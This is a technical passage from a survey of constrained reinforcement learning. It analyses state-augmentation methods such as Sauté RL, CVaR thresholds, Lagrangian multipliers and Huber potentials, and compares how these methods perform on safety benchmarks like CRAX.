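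The penalty is also harder to design. With a single flat penalty, an agent that has exceeded its noise budget has no remaining reason to avoid collisions. Separate penalties give it one, but they can conflict. Suppose exceeding the collision budget incurs a one-off penalty of 1,000, and driving faster lowers the chance of this by 5 percentage points but exceeds the noise budget. Driving faster then reduces the expected collision penalty by 50, so the noise penalty has to exceed 50 plus any reward for arriving sooner. If the designer raises the collision penalty to 10,000, the noise penalty has to exceed 500 plus that reward. Changing one penalty at a time can therefore lead the agent to exceed a budget it previously stayed within.

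### What clean test runs show

Even with one budget, accurate costs and a safe optimal policy, the theorems do not guarantee that a trained network will stay within the budget, so designers have to test it.

If a policy overspends with probability $p$ in each independent run, it gets through $N$ runs without a breach with probability $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

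$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence when a test has found no breaches.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the chance of overspending |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 125 | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Sootla and colleagues usually trained five policies per method and tested each on 100 runs. They describe the Sauté agents that swing up a pendulum as safe almost surely because all of their test runs stayed within budget. Staying within budget on all 500 runs supports a breach rate below about 0.6%. An agent that exceeds its budget once in 1,000 runs would still have a 61% chance of passing all 500. For one of the model-based algorithms, they used 25 runs per policy, or 125 in all, which only supports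 a breach rate below 2.4%. Confirming the drone's breach rate of 6 in 10 million would take about 5 million runs without a breach.

The figure of 0.6% applies to the average of the five policies. A designer who deploys one of them has only 100 clean runs for that policy, which gives a limit of 3%. A designer who trains a new policy with the same method has even weaker evidence, because training varies. If a fraction $q$ of training runs produced unsafe policies, the probability of five safe ones in a row would be $(1-q)^5$, which is 5% at $q = 0.45$. Five safe policies therefore do not rule out that nearly half of all training runs produce unsafe ones.

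A single run over budget is enough to show that a policy breaks an almost-sure constraint, but summary statistics can hide such a run. Sootla and colleagues logged costs while training Sauté on a task with a simulated car, and the 99% quantile was zero while the average was 0.22. At most 1% of the runs had any cost, so those runs must have averaged about 22 or more. Sootla and colleagues set the budget to roughly the average cost of an unconstrained agent, about 20, so at least one run must have exceeded it. They also report a few runs over budget in separate tests of trained policies in Safety Gym.

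The rule of three also holds only if the test runs are a fair sample of the conditions the agent will face. The pendulum tests all started near the hanging position, so the 0.6% limit does not apply to a pendulum that starts elsewhere. If a designer uses the same runs to choose among training settings, the chosen policy's clean record may be partly luck, and a valid limit has to be calculated from a fresh set of runs.

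## State variables for constraints on averages and tails

The sign of the remaining budget shows whether a run has broken an almost-sure constraint. But a policy can meet a constraint on the average or the tail even if some of its runs go far over the limit. Sootla and colleagues still gave the remaining budget to Lagrangian learners with average constraints in their Simmer work, where it mainly made learning easier. Other researchers have put a different quantity in the state, chosen to fit the constraint.

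### A threshold for the tail

Suppose the limit applies to the tail, so that $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$. In the CVaR formula, only the cost above a threshold $\nu$ counts. Chow and colleagues therefore track how far a run is from that threshold:

$$x_0 = \nu, \qquad x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

This is the update for the remaining budget with a different starting value. At the end of the run, the agent pays

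$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\max(-x_T,\,0),$$

where $\lambda$ is a Lagrangian multiplier. The penalty is zero for a run that ends below the threshold and grows in proportion to the overshoot for the rest. For fixed $\nu$ and $\lambda$, this gives an ordinary MDP with a Bellman equation. Chow and colleagues credit the underlying idea to Bäuerle and Ott (2011), who showed that the best policy for such a problem needs only the current state, the time step and the accumulated discounted cost.

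In the rough-ground task with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $d = 3$, the average cost of the worst half of runs may not exceed 3.

| Policy at the junction | Average reward | Average cost of the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the shortcut | 10 | 4 |
| Shortcut after smooth ground, and half the time after rough | 8.5 | 3 |
| Shortcut only after smooth ground | 7 | 2 |

The best policy within the limit is in the middle row. Its threshold is $\nu = 2$, so $x$ is 0 at the junction after rough ground and 2 after smooth ground. Taking the shortcut after rough ground brings $x$ to $-2$. A negative $x$ means only that the run is in the tail, whereas a negative remaining budget would mean that the run had failed. A quarter of the best policy's runs end with $x$ negative.

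Chow and colleagues need the multiplier because the constraint permits some overshoot and the designer does not know in advance how large the penalty for it should be. In this example, the penalty for an overshoot of 2 is $4\lambda$, the same as Jiang and colleagues' penalty of $\lambda C$ for that run. The agent therefore switches at $\lambda = 1.5$ again, and the mixture in the middle row can at best tie with other policies. An almost-sure constraint avoids this problem in principle, because its penalty can't be too large.

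Chow and colleagues cite Bäuerle and Ott, and Ott's earlier thesis, for the claim that a deterministic policy is optimal under a CVaR constraint. The claim holds once $\nu$ and $\lambda$ are fixed, but the best deterministic policy that stays within the limit here earns 7, not 8.5.

The algorithm has to learn the threshold $\nu$, the policy and the multiplier together. It raises $\nu$ when more than a share $1-\alpha$ of runs exceed $\nu$, and lowers it when fewer do. The threshold changes fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest of all, so Chow and colleagues can treat the slower quantities as fixed when they analyse the faster ones. They prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, which may be worse than the best one.

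Sootla and colleagues object that this state suits only CVaR constraints and still requires solving a Lagrangian problem. Jiang and colleagues penalise the excess over the limit itself, so they don't need a learned threshold.

### Risk as the objective

The multiplier is unnecessary if the designer wants to maximise a risk measure instead of limiting one. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, show how to reduce a whole family of such problems to ordinary reinforcement learning. For a total reward $R$ and a utility function $u$, an optimized certainty equivalent is

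$$\mathrm{OCE}_u = \max_b \big\{\, b + \mathbb{E}[u(R - b)] \,\big\}.$$

With $u(t) = \min(t/\tau, 0)$, the measure is the average reward over the worst fraction $\tau$ of runs, which is the reward version of the CVaR used above. A quadratic $u$ gives a trade-off between mean and variance, and an exponential $u$ gives entropic risk.

The construction adds a number $b$ to the state. Wang and colleagues call $b$ a budget, although it is closer to a target. It falls by the reward earned at each step, $b_{t+1} = b_t - r_t$. The agent receives nothing until the last step, when it receives $u$ applied to the final reward minus the remaining target. If $b$ is still positive after the final reward is subtracted, the agent has missed the target, whereas a positive remaining safety budget means the agent has stayed within its limit.

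Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 3 with equal probability. It then chooses between a sure reward of 2 and a gamble that pays 0 or 5 with equal probability. The designer wants the highest average reward over the worst three quarters of runs, so $\tau = 0.75$. (Wang and colleagues scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1, which changes nothing here.) For each starting target, the agent solves an ordinary problem:

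| Starting target | Best choice after 0 | Best choice after 3 | Target plus expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sure reward | Either | 2.33 |
| 4 | Either | Sure reward | 2.67 |
| 5 | Gamble | Sure reward | 3.33 |
| 6 | Gamble | Sure reward | 3.00 |

The best starting target is 5. An agent that has received nothing still needs 5, so it takes the gamble, the only option that can pay that much. An agent that has received 3 needs 2 more and takes the sure reward. An agent that could not see its earlier reward would do best to take the sure reward every time, scoring 3.00.

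The proof follows the same two stages. The designer maximises over both the policy and $b$, and the order of two maximisations doesn't matter, so one can find the best policy for each $b$ and then choose the best $b$. This doesn't work for a CVaR constraint, because the agent maximises over its policy while the multiplier takes the value that is worst for the agent, and swapping a maximum and a minimum can change the result.

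Wang and colleagues also bound a learner's regret, which is the total reward it loses, over all its training runs, compared with the best policy. If the learner explores by assuming untested actions are good, its regret in the risk objective is at most a constant times its ordinary regret on the enlarged problem, plus a slack term that is zero for some learners. For CVaR the constant is $1/\tau$, so the bound is 100 times looser for a designer who cares about the worst 1% of runs. The extra variable adds little to the amount of data needed, because its update is known and the learner has to estimate only the original environment.

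One way to avoid the extra variable is to apply the risk measure at each step to the current reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. The current state is then enough. However, as Wang and colleagues point out, this can be too cautious in some cases and too risky in others, and the resulting number is harder to interpret.

### Putting the multiplier in the state

Some tasks have no natural end, and the designer limits a long-run average instead of an episode total. For these tasks, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) adds the Lagrangian multiplier to the state, because a fixed multiplier can fail even when it has exactly the right value.

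In their example, an agent patrols between a base $R_0$ and two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it may stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise maximise its time at the base. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every step spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

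A designer trying to produce this behaviour by weighting rewards would give 1 for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in $R_2$.

| Weights | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Returns to the base every second step | At most half its time is left for the two regions, which need two thirds |
| $\lambda_1$ above 1 and above $\lambda_2$ | Stays in $R_1$ for ever | Never visits $R_2$ |
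| $\lambda_2$ above 1 and above $\lambda_1$ | Stays in $R_2$ for ever | Never visits $R_1$ |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything, since every step earns 1 | The optimal policy ties with every other |

No weighting has the optimal policy as its only solution. The Lagrangian problem gives the right optimal value, and its solutions at the best multiplier include the optimal policy, but they may also include many policies that break the constraint. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such ties are common, because an unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained one often needs a randomized policy, and both can be optimal for the same weighted reward only if they tie. The rough-ground task with a CVaR limit has the same problem at $\lambda = 1.5$.

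One method trains a single policy $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$ that maximises the weighted reward for every value of the multipliers $\lambda$. After training, the agent keeps updating the multipliers while it operates. It uses the usual Lagrangian update, except that each multiplier changes according to the shortfall against its own requirement.

With a step size of $\eta = 0.5$, $\lambda_1$ rises by $0.5 \times 1/3 \approx 0.17$ after a period spent entirely outside $R_1$ and falls by 0.33 after a period spent entirely inside it. Once $\lambda_1$ passes 1 and exceeds $\lambda_2$, the agent goes to $R_1$ and stays there until $\lambda_1$ has fallen again. No single policy it uses meets both requirements, but switching between them does. An ordinary Lagrangian learner discards the multiplier after training and keeps only the last policy, which in this task could be one that never leaves $R_1$.

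Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and that the expected average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds how far the reward for any requirement can be from its target in one step. At $\eta = 0.01$ and $B = 1$, that is 0.005 per step. The theorem assumes that some policy meets all requirements with some margin, that each period's average is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average, and that the policy is exactly optimal for each multiplier. The guarantee is weaker than an almost-sure constraint on an episode, because an agent could violate a requirement for the first million steps without affecting an average over infinitely many.

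A simulation of the patrol compared the method with a learner that adjusted its policy and its multiplier at the same time. The learner had to relearn what to do after its multiplier crossed 1, so its policy switched about 8,000 periods later, and its violation grew in the meantime. The policy trained on all multipliers switched immediately. A larger test used four regions in a continuous space with requirements of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met them. That test rewarded only visits to the regions, so it shows that the method can satisfy requirements but not how much reward it gives up to do so.

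### Tracking cost instead of a multiplier

Sootla and colleagues argue in *Sauté RL* that the state does not need a multiplier, because the agent can track its accumulated safety cost directly. They add that a multiplier is a less intuitive measure of risk during an episode, and that one policy can serve several budgets if the variable that tracks this cost starts at the budget.

The argument for tracking the remaining budget is good when an episode has a fixed budget, because the remaining budget is the amount of cost the agent can still incur and does not depend on a step size or weighting. The argument is weaker for a constraint on a long-run average. In a task that never ends, total cost grows without limit, and there is no fixed budget to subtract it from. The designer has to credit the agent with an allowance at each step and track the difference between the total allowance and the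 total cost.

That difference is nearly the same as the multiplier. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that if the multiplier starts at zero and is never clipped at its floor of zero, it equals a constant times the accumulated shortfall against the requirement. The floor limits how much credit an agent can save up by exceeding the requirement. The two constructions therefore store much the same information and differ mainly in the reward. With a multiplier in the state, the reward is a sum weighted by the multipliers, and the designer must keep track of how those weights are scaled.

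### Accumulated violation and the Huber potential

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, by Yu, Bae and Lee (September 2026), tracks the violation directly and derives a new reward from it. At each step the agent earns a reward $r$ between 0 and 1 and a constraint signal $g$ between $-1$ and 1, whose long-run average must be at least zero. For a safety cost with an allowance of 0.5 per step, $g = 0.5 - c$. The agent carries its accumulated violation

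$$v_1 = 0, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t - g(s_t,a_t),$$

which the algorithm rounds to a fine grid. A positive $v$ is a debt and a negative one a surplus. Apart from the sign, it works like a remaining budget that starts at zero and receives an allowance at every step. Unlike Sauté's budget, it can recover after a breach.

The agent's reward is its original reward adjusted by the change in a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a penalty to each level of debt:

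$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(v_t) - \Phi(v_{t+1}), \qquad
\Phi(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & v \le 0,\\ \Lambda v^2/(2W) & 0 < v \le W,\\ \Lambda\,(v - W/2) & v > W. \end{cases}$$

This is a Huber potential, which is quadratic for small debts and linear for large ones. The agent loses reward as its debt grows and regains the same amount when it repays the debt.

With $\Lambda = 4$ and $W = 2$, $\Phi(v) = v^2$ for debts up to 2. An agent with an allowance of 0.5 incurs a safety cost of 1 and earns a reward of 1 on each of the first two steps. On the third step it incurs no cost and earns no reward.

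| Step | Safety cost | Debt before | Debt after | Change in $\Phi$ | Reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total | 2 | | | +0.25 | 2 | 1.75 |

The same action incurs a penalty of 0.25 at the first step and 0.75 at the second, because by then the agent is already in debt. The slope of $\Phi$ acts as a multiplier that depends on the state. It is zero when the agent has a surplus, rises with the debt, and never exceeds $\Lambda$.

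The intermediate terms cancel in the total. Each $\Phi(v_t)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the one at the start, which is zero, and the one at the end. Over $T$ steps this telescoping sum gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t - \Phi(v_{T+1}).$$

In the example, $1.75 = 2 - 0.25$. The total penalty depends only on the final debt, so the agent loses nothing overall for a violation that it later makes up for. Sauté's reward instead penalises every step after a breach. That suits a limit that no run may cross, but it would be wrong for a limit on an average, where a bad hour followed by a careful one is acceptable.

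The learning guarantees require bounded rewards, and the linear part of the potential keeps each step's reward within fixed bounds. With a purely quadratic potential, the penalty for one more unit of violation would grow with the debt, which can grow with the length of the run.

### The guarantee

With high probability, the method's regret and total violation over $T$ steps both grow no faster than $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors and task-dependent constants. Regret is the total reward lost relative to the best stationary policy that meets the constraint, and total violation is the sum of $-g$ over the actual run. If the total violation were exactly $\sqrt T$, the average per step would be 0.01 after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a million.

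The proof first bounds the sum of the regret and $\Phi(v_{T+1})$ by a multiple of $\sqrt T$. Because $\Phi$ is never negative, this also bounds the regret. Bounding the violation takes another step, because an agent could break the constraint to get more reward than the best permitted policy, and its negative regret could then offset a large penalty. If some policy meets the constraint with a margin of $\gamma_s$ per step, however, each unit of violation can add at most about $1/\gamma_s$ units of reward. Yu, Bae and Lee set $\Lambda = 2/\gamma_s$, so the penalty for a large debt is about twice the reward it can add. With a margin of 0.5, a debt of 100 could add about 200 units of reward, but the penalty would be close to 400. A finite penalty is therefore enough, though the designer must know the margin.

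The theorem also requires the task to have finitely many states and actions. The agent must know the reward and the constraint signal in advance, but need not know the transition probabilities. The MDP must be weakly communicating, which means that the agent can travel between any two states, apart from some that it eventually leaves for good under every stationary policy. An optimal stationary policy must exist, with the same long-run averages from every starting state. The algorithm also takes as input two numbers that measure how much the optimal policy's long-term prospects vary between states. A designer would rarely know these numbers before solving the task.

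The bounds also contain a factor of $S^2A$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. Yu, Bae and Lee tested the method on a task with 8 states and 2 actions for 32,000 steps. For that task, $S^2A\sqrt T$ is already about 23,000 before the other factors, so the theorem guarantees little at that length, and the experiment is more informative. Averaged over 10 trials, regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps, and both were lower than those of an earlier multiplier-based method. One competing method's violation grew in proportion to the number of steps, and another collected more reward than the constrained optimum by violating the constraint throughout. The researchers calculated the margin and the two other inputs from the true model, and left the constants and logarithms out of the exploration bonus, the extra value the algorithm gives to actions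 it has rarely tried. When they multiplied that bonus by 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, regret and violation both grew slowly at the three smallest values.

### Why a fixed reward helps

The earlier multiplier-based method divides the run into $K$ episodes of $H$ steps and updates $\lambda$ after each one. The agent's reward in episode $k$ is $r + \lambda_k g$, so old value estimates go out of date, as in any Lagrangian method. One update can also move the multiplier a long way, because the violation of a whole episode can be as large as $H$. The standard analysis then has an error term of the form

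$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta K H^2}{2}.$$

Reducing the step size $\eta$ increases the first part and decreases the second. The best choice of $\eta$ gives an error of order $H\sqrt K$, which equals $\sqrt{HT}$ because $KH = T$. Treating an endless task as a series of episodes adds another error of order $K = T/H$. Longer episodes reduce this error but increase the first. The two errors balance at $H = T^{1/3}$, where both are of order $T^{2/3}$. This was the best rate that any efficient algorithm had reached in this setting. For a million steps, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

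When the state includes the violation, the reward for a given state, debt and action never changes. The debt still changes the agent's incentives, but the agent observes the debt and can calculate its next value exactly. What the agent learned about a debt of 3 early in the run is still useful when the debt returns to 3 much later. Tracking the debt also adds no new probabilities to estimate, since each visit to a state improves the agent's model of the environment for every level of debt. The error from the moving multiplier disappears, and episodes of length $\sqrt T$ then give the $\sqrt T$ rate.

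This requires more computation because the algorithm plans for every combination of state and debt. Its grid can have up to $4T^{3/2}$ values of debt, or about 23 million for a run of 32,000 steps. The running time is polynomial and grows as $T^{5/2}$.

The advantage also depends on the state space being small. Yu, Bae and Lee considered tasks with too many states to list, in which the agent must estimate values from features of each state and action. The estimate at one debt depends on the estimates at all the debts reachable from it in one step, and a finer grid makes this dependence worse. A coarser grid compensates for this but returns the rate to $T^{2/3}$, the same as for the multiplier-based method. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can reach $\sqrt T$ in this setting.

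## Results against Lagrangian methods

Sauté and Lagrangian methods can both be used when each episode has a fixed budget. Sootla and colleagues reported in 2022 that Sauté kept far more runs within budget than Lagrangian methods did, with a small loss of reward. Two other groups tested Sauté in 2026. In one test, it was the least safe of eight methods apart from a learner that ignored safety. In the other, it exceeded the limit in more than 40% of late training runs on two of four tasks.

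### Sauté's own experiments

Sootla and colleagues used five simulated tasks.

| Task | What the agent has to do | What incurs safety cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Swing a pole upright | Holding the pole near an angle 25° from upright | 30 |
| Double pendulum | Balance a jointed pole | Holding the first pole near the same angle | 40 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm | Bringing the arm close to a marked point | 10 |
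| Point Goal | Drive a simple robot to a goal | Each step inside a hazard near the goal | 20 |
| Car Goal | Drive a simulated car to a goal | The same | about 20 |

As described earlier, they tested five trained policies per method on 100 runs each. The baselines were Lagrangian versions of TRPO, PPO and SAC, the PID Lagrangian method, CPO, and a Lagrangian method with a CVaR constraint. The CVaR version limits the average cost of the worst 1% of runs, so it approximates an almost-sure constraint. (They write this as $\alpha = 0.01$, but in the CVaR formula given earlier it corresponds to $\alpha = 0.99$.)

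On the pendulum, TRPO, PPO and SAC with Sauté's wrapper stayed within budget in every test run. Their Lagrangian versions and CPO all exceeded it in some runs. Sauté SAC did best overall. The two model-based algorithms also stayed within budget but lost some reward.

Sootla and colleagues used only TRPO for the remaining tasks. They chose it because it allowed a fair comparison with CPO, which is closely related to TRPO, and because Sauté TRPO came closer to the reward of its Lagrangian counterpart than Sauté PPO and Sauté SAC did to theirs. The later results therefore cover only the algorithm with which Sauté lost the least reward compared with the Lagrangian method.

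The double pendulum task is designed so that reward and safety cost rise together. Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met the limit on average by pursuing reward from some starting positions and safety from others. Some of their runs looked much like those of an unconstrained agent. Sauté TRPO had the best overall performance.

They used the same task to test whether the method needs both the observed budget and the penalty. The agent became too cautious without the observed budget, and behaved much like ordinary TRPO without the penalty. The second result is expected, because an agent that sees its remaining budget but isn't penalized for exceeding it has no reason to save any.

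The paper gives exact figures for the other three tasks. "90%" and "99%" are the cost levels that 90% and 99% of runs did not exceed.

| Method | Reacher: reward | Reacher: cost (mean, 90%, 99%) | Point Goal: reward | Point Goal: cost | Car Goal: reward | Car Goal: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained TRPO | −60.85 | 18.2, 19.1, 19.4 | 2.89 | 16.2, 52, 55 | 2.96 | 19.9, 52, 68 |
| Sauté TRPO | −61.35 | 4.5, 8.8, 9.1 | 2.77 | 0.19, 0, 0 | 2.81 | 0.22, 0, 0 |
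| Lagrangian TRPO | −61.15 | 6.4, 12.4, 14.9 | 2.96 | 19.2, 52, 55 | 2.91 | 16.7, 51, 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | −61.17 | 5.7, 10.0, 10.9 | 2.90 | 18.2, 52, 60 | 2.91 | 13.7, 48, 83 |
| CPO | −60.88 | 10.0, 11.7, 13.2 | 2.93 | 17.9, 52, 58 | 2.91 | 16.8, 53, 73 |
| CVaR Lagrangian | −60.91 | 7.8, 13.9, 17.4 | 2.90 | 0.93, 0, 33 | 2.72 | 1.0, 0, 39 |

On Point Goal, Sauté earned about 6% less reward than Lagrangian TRPO and had a hundredth of the average safety cost. At least 99% of Sauté's runs had no safety cost. Lagrangian TRPO kept its average cost within the limit, but at least one in ten of its runs had a cost of 52 or more, over two and a half times the budget.

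### How much the limit constrained the baselines

On the two driving tasks, the limit on average cost barely constrained the Lagrangian methods, because it roughly equalled the average cost of an unconstrained agent. On Point Goal, the unconstrained agent had an average cost of 16.2, already below the limit of 20. Lagrangian TRPO, the PID method and CPO all had a slightly higher average cost than that agent. If there is no violation to correct at the start, the multiplier drifts towards zero, and the agent then pursues reward alone.

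The Lagrangian agent's costs on Point Goal, with an average of 19.2 and a 90% level of 52, would fit a robot that drives through the hazard in about 37% of its runs, at a cost of 52 each time, and avoids it in the rest. A limit of 20 on the average cost permits this. With a limit of 5, such an agent could have crossed the hazard in at most about one run in ten, and the gap between the methods would have been smaller.

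The driving results support the claim that an average limit can leave many runs far over budget, but they are much weaker evidence of how Sauté compares with a Lagrangian method whose limit is binding.

The CVaR method is a better comparison on these tasks because it constrains the worst runs. On Point Goal it got slightly more reward than Sauté, and at least 90% of its runs had no cost. But the 99% level of its cost was 33, so more than 1% of its runs went over budget. Most of Sauté's advantage over the other Lagrangian methods therefore came from constraining individual runs, and a smaller part from how it enforces that constraint.

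Reacher is the only task in the table where the average limit clearly mattered, because the unconstrained agent's cost was 18.2 against a budget of 10. Sauté kept at least 99% of runs below 9.2. Lagrangian TRPO exceeded the budget in more than a tenth of its runs, although its average cost was only 6.4. The PID method came closer to staying within the budget, with at least 99% of runs at or below 10.9. Sauté had the lowest reward, but all six rewards lie within 0.5 of one another. Sootla and colleagues report that none of the Lagrangian algorithms converged on this task, so Sauté is being compared with algorithms that had not finished learning.

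Sauté left about 99% of its budget unused on Point Goal, with an average cost of 0.19 when the almost-sure constraint allows up to 20 in every run. That may be too cautious, but the rest of the budget may have been of little use here. If crossing the hazard takes about 52 steps, a budget of 20 is only enough to cut a corner. Sootla and colleagues found that most of Sauté's runs got as much reward as Lagrangian TRPO's, and that its average was lower because of a few runs in which the agent seemed to put safety ahead of the task.

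The figures in the table were measured during training, while the agent was still exploring. Sootla and colleagues reported results this way because the original PID study had, and they used the same procedure for every method.

They also tuned different methods on different tasks. On the double pendulum and Reacher, they searched for better settings for Lagrangian TRPO and kept Sauté's defaults. On the driving tasks, they searched for better settings for Sauté and, in the separate tests of trained policies, kept the defaults for TRPO, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO. The settings they chose for Sauté on the driving tasks included 10,000 steps per update, ten times the listed default. Their search for Sauté also included a learning rate for the penalty, although Sauté has no multiplier to learn, so the description may be partly mistaken. They report putting significant effort into tuning the PID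 method but finding little difference from Lagrangian TRPO.

### CRAX: eight tasks and an average limit

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated robot tasks, each with three levels of difficulty, that run on graphics processors to make large comparisons practical. They trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds and counted it as safe on a task if its average cost per episode was below 25.

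They ran every method in a version based on PPO or with a similar set-up. Apart from Sauté and the two Lagrangian methods, these were:

- PPOCost, which subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1.
- P3O, which penalises violations and raises the penalty coefficient while they continue.
- FOCOPS, which keeps each new policy close to the last one, much like CPO.
- CRPO, which takes a step to raise reward if the estimated cost is within the limit, and a step to lower cost if it is not.

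The table gives the percentage of the eight tasks on which each method was safe and the number of the 24 task levels on which it earned the highest reward of any safe method.

| Method | Safe at level 1 | Safe at level 2 | Safe at level 3 | Safe overall | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 2 |
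| PID Lagrangian | 100% | 50% | 88% | 79% | 1 |
| Sauté PPO | 38% | 25% | 12% | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | 75% | 62% | 38% | 58% | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method. Its only failure was an average cost of 25.3 on one task. But it often earned less reward as a result, and it earned none on the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot has to keep its feet off the ground.

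Sauté was safe in six of the 24 cases. In three of them, plain PPO, which doesn't try to limit cost, was also safe. The others were the three levels of Reacher Reach, in which a robot arm has to reach a target among flat hazards. This is the only task where Sauté's treatment of cost turned an unsafe result into a safe one.

The level 1 results show the size of the failures. Each cell gives reward and then average cost.

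| Task, level 1 | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Sauté PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 36.6, cost 100 | 34.3, cost 24.9 | 33.9, cost 94 |
| Point Push | 64.5, cost 228 | 26.6, cost 17.6 | 41.7, cost 244 |
| Point Circle | 127, cost 45 | 89.9, cost 25.3 | 120, cost 46 |
| Reacher Reach | 206, cost 85 | 100, cost 23.9 | 177, cost 6.2 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 5,376, cost 1,153 | 2,443, cost 12.0 | 2,867, cost 481 |
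| Spider Lift | 16.8, cost 60 | 15.5, cost 9.6 | 11.7, cost 50 |
| Walker Pathway | 8,262, cost 15.0 | 8,974, cost 16.6 | 9,095, cost 17.7 |
| Humanoid Height | 5,230, cost 20.2 | 2,793, cost 6.4 | 4,848, cost 17.3 |

Sauté's average cost was at least 46 on each of the five level 1 tasks it failed, so the strict cut-off at 25 does not explain its score. The cut-off can penalise a method for a trivial overshoot, as when FOCOPS failed Point Goal at level 1 with an average cost of 25.1. On Point Push, Sauté incurred more cost than plain PPO and earned less reward.

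### What Sauté's agent was limiting in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues trained Sauté with a discount of 0.99 on the safety cost and then evaluated it on undiscounted cost. The two can be very different in a long episode, as the section on the remaining budget explained. Episodes in CRAX last between 200 and 2,000 steps.

Suppose an agent starts with a budget of 25 and each unsafe step costs 1. After 138 steps without cost, its remaining budget has grown to 100, enough to pay 1 at every later step. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it can therefore take an unsafe step at each of the 862 steps that remain and never receive a penalty. Its undiscounted cost is 862, more than 34 times the limit. (If CRAX shrinks the starting budget to allow for the discount, as OmniSafe does, the agent starts with 2.5 units and has to wait about 370 steps instead.)

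A perfectly trained Sauté agent could therefore fail the CRAX test without breaking the constraint it was trained on. The discount matters less in short episodes, and Reacher Reach, the task where Sauté did well, has the shortest episodes. Sootla and colleagues avoided the mismatch by using a discount of 1.

Tomilin and colleagues varied the discount and the penalty on three level 1 tasks, with three seeds per setting. They changed one at a time and kept the other at its default, marked here with an asterisk.

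| Setting | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.95 | 36.9, cost 99.8 | 54.7, cost 84.5 | 194.4, cost 102.2 |
| Discount 0.99* | 34.6, cost 93.6 | 16.6, cost 48.4 | 24.8, cost 12.1 |
| Discount 0.999 | −0.6, cost 0.2 | −5.1, cost 4.0 | 34.4, cost 11.4 |
| Penalty −1* | 34.6, cost 93.6 | 16.6, cost 48.4 | 24.8, cost 12.1 |
| Penalty −5 | 20.1, cost 92.8 | −12.4, cost 7.6 | −27.7, cost 8.8 |
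| Penalty −20 | −11.2, cost 12.2 | −26.4, cost 4.5 | −135.3, cost 7.9 |

With a discount of 0.999, Sauté met the limit on all three tasks. This supports the idea that the discount caused many of its failures. At this discount, an agent with a budget of 25 can incur at most about 68 units of undiscounted cost in 1,000 steps, and only by waiting until the end.

But the agent then earned almost no reward on two of the tasks. PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.5 on Point Goal in the same experiments. The penalty may be the cause. On Point Goal, plain PPO earns about 37 over a whole episode of 1,000 steps, so a penalty of 1 per step after a breach halfway through subtracts about 500 from the agent's reward. An agent that constantly breaches the budget early in training may learn to stay away from everything, and the average cost of 0.2 is what one would expect from a robot that hardly moves. Tomilin and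 colleagues tried only larger penalties, and only with a discount of 0.99. A smaller penalty with a discount of 0.999 or 1 might have preserved both safety and reward, but they did not test this.

The reported rewards for Sauté seem to include its own penalties. The reward in Reacher Reach depends on how close the arm is to its target, with a bonus for reaching it, so an episode's total should never be negative, yet Sauté's average is −135. If the penalties are included, the figures understate how well Sauté's policies did the tasks whenever they exceeded the budget. The reported costs would not be affected.

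The two sets of results also disagree with each other. With the settings marked as defaults, Sauté earned a reward of 177 on Reacher Reach in the main comparison and 24.8 in the later one, both after 500 million steps. Its cost on Point Push fell from 244 to 48, and PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Reacher Reach fell from 100 to 57. Differences between seeds could be the reason, since the later experiments used three seeds instead of ten. Either way, Sauté ranked first only on Reacher Reach, and that result is weak evidence that it is good at the task.

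### SteinGate: counting the runs over budget

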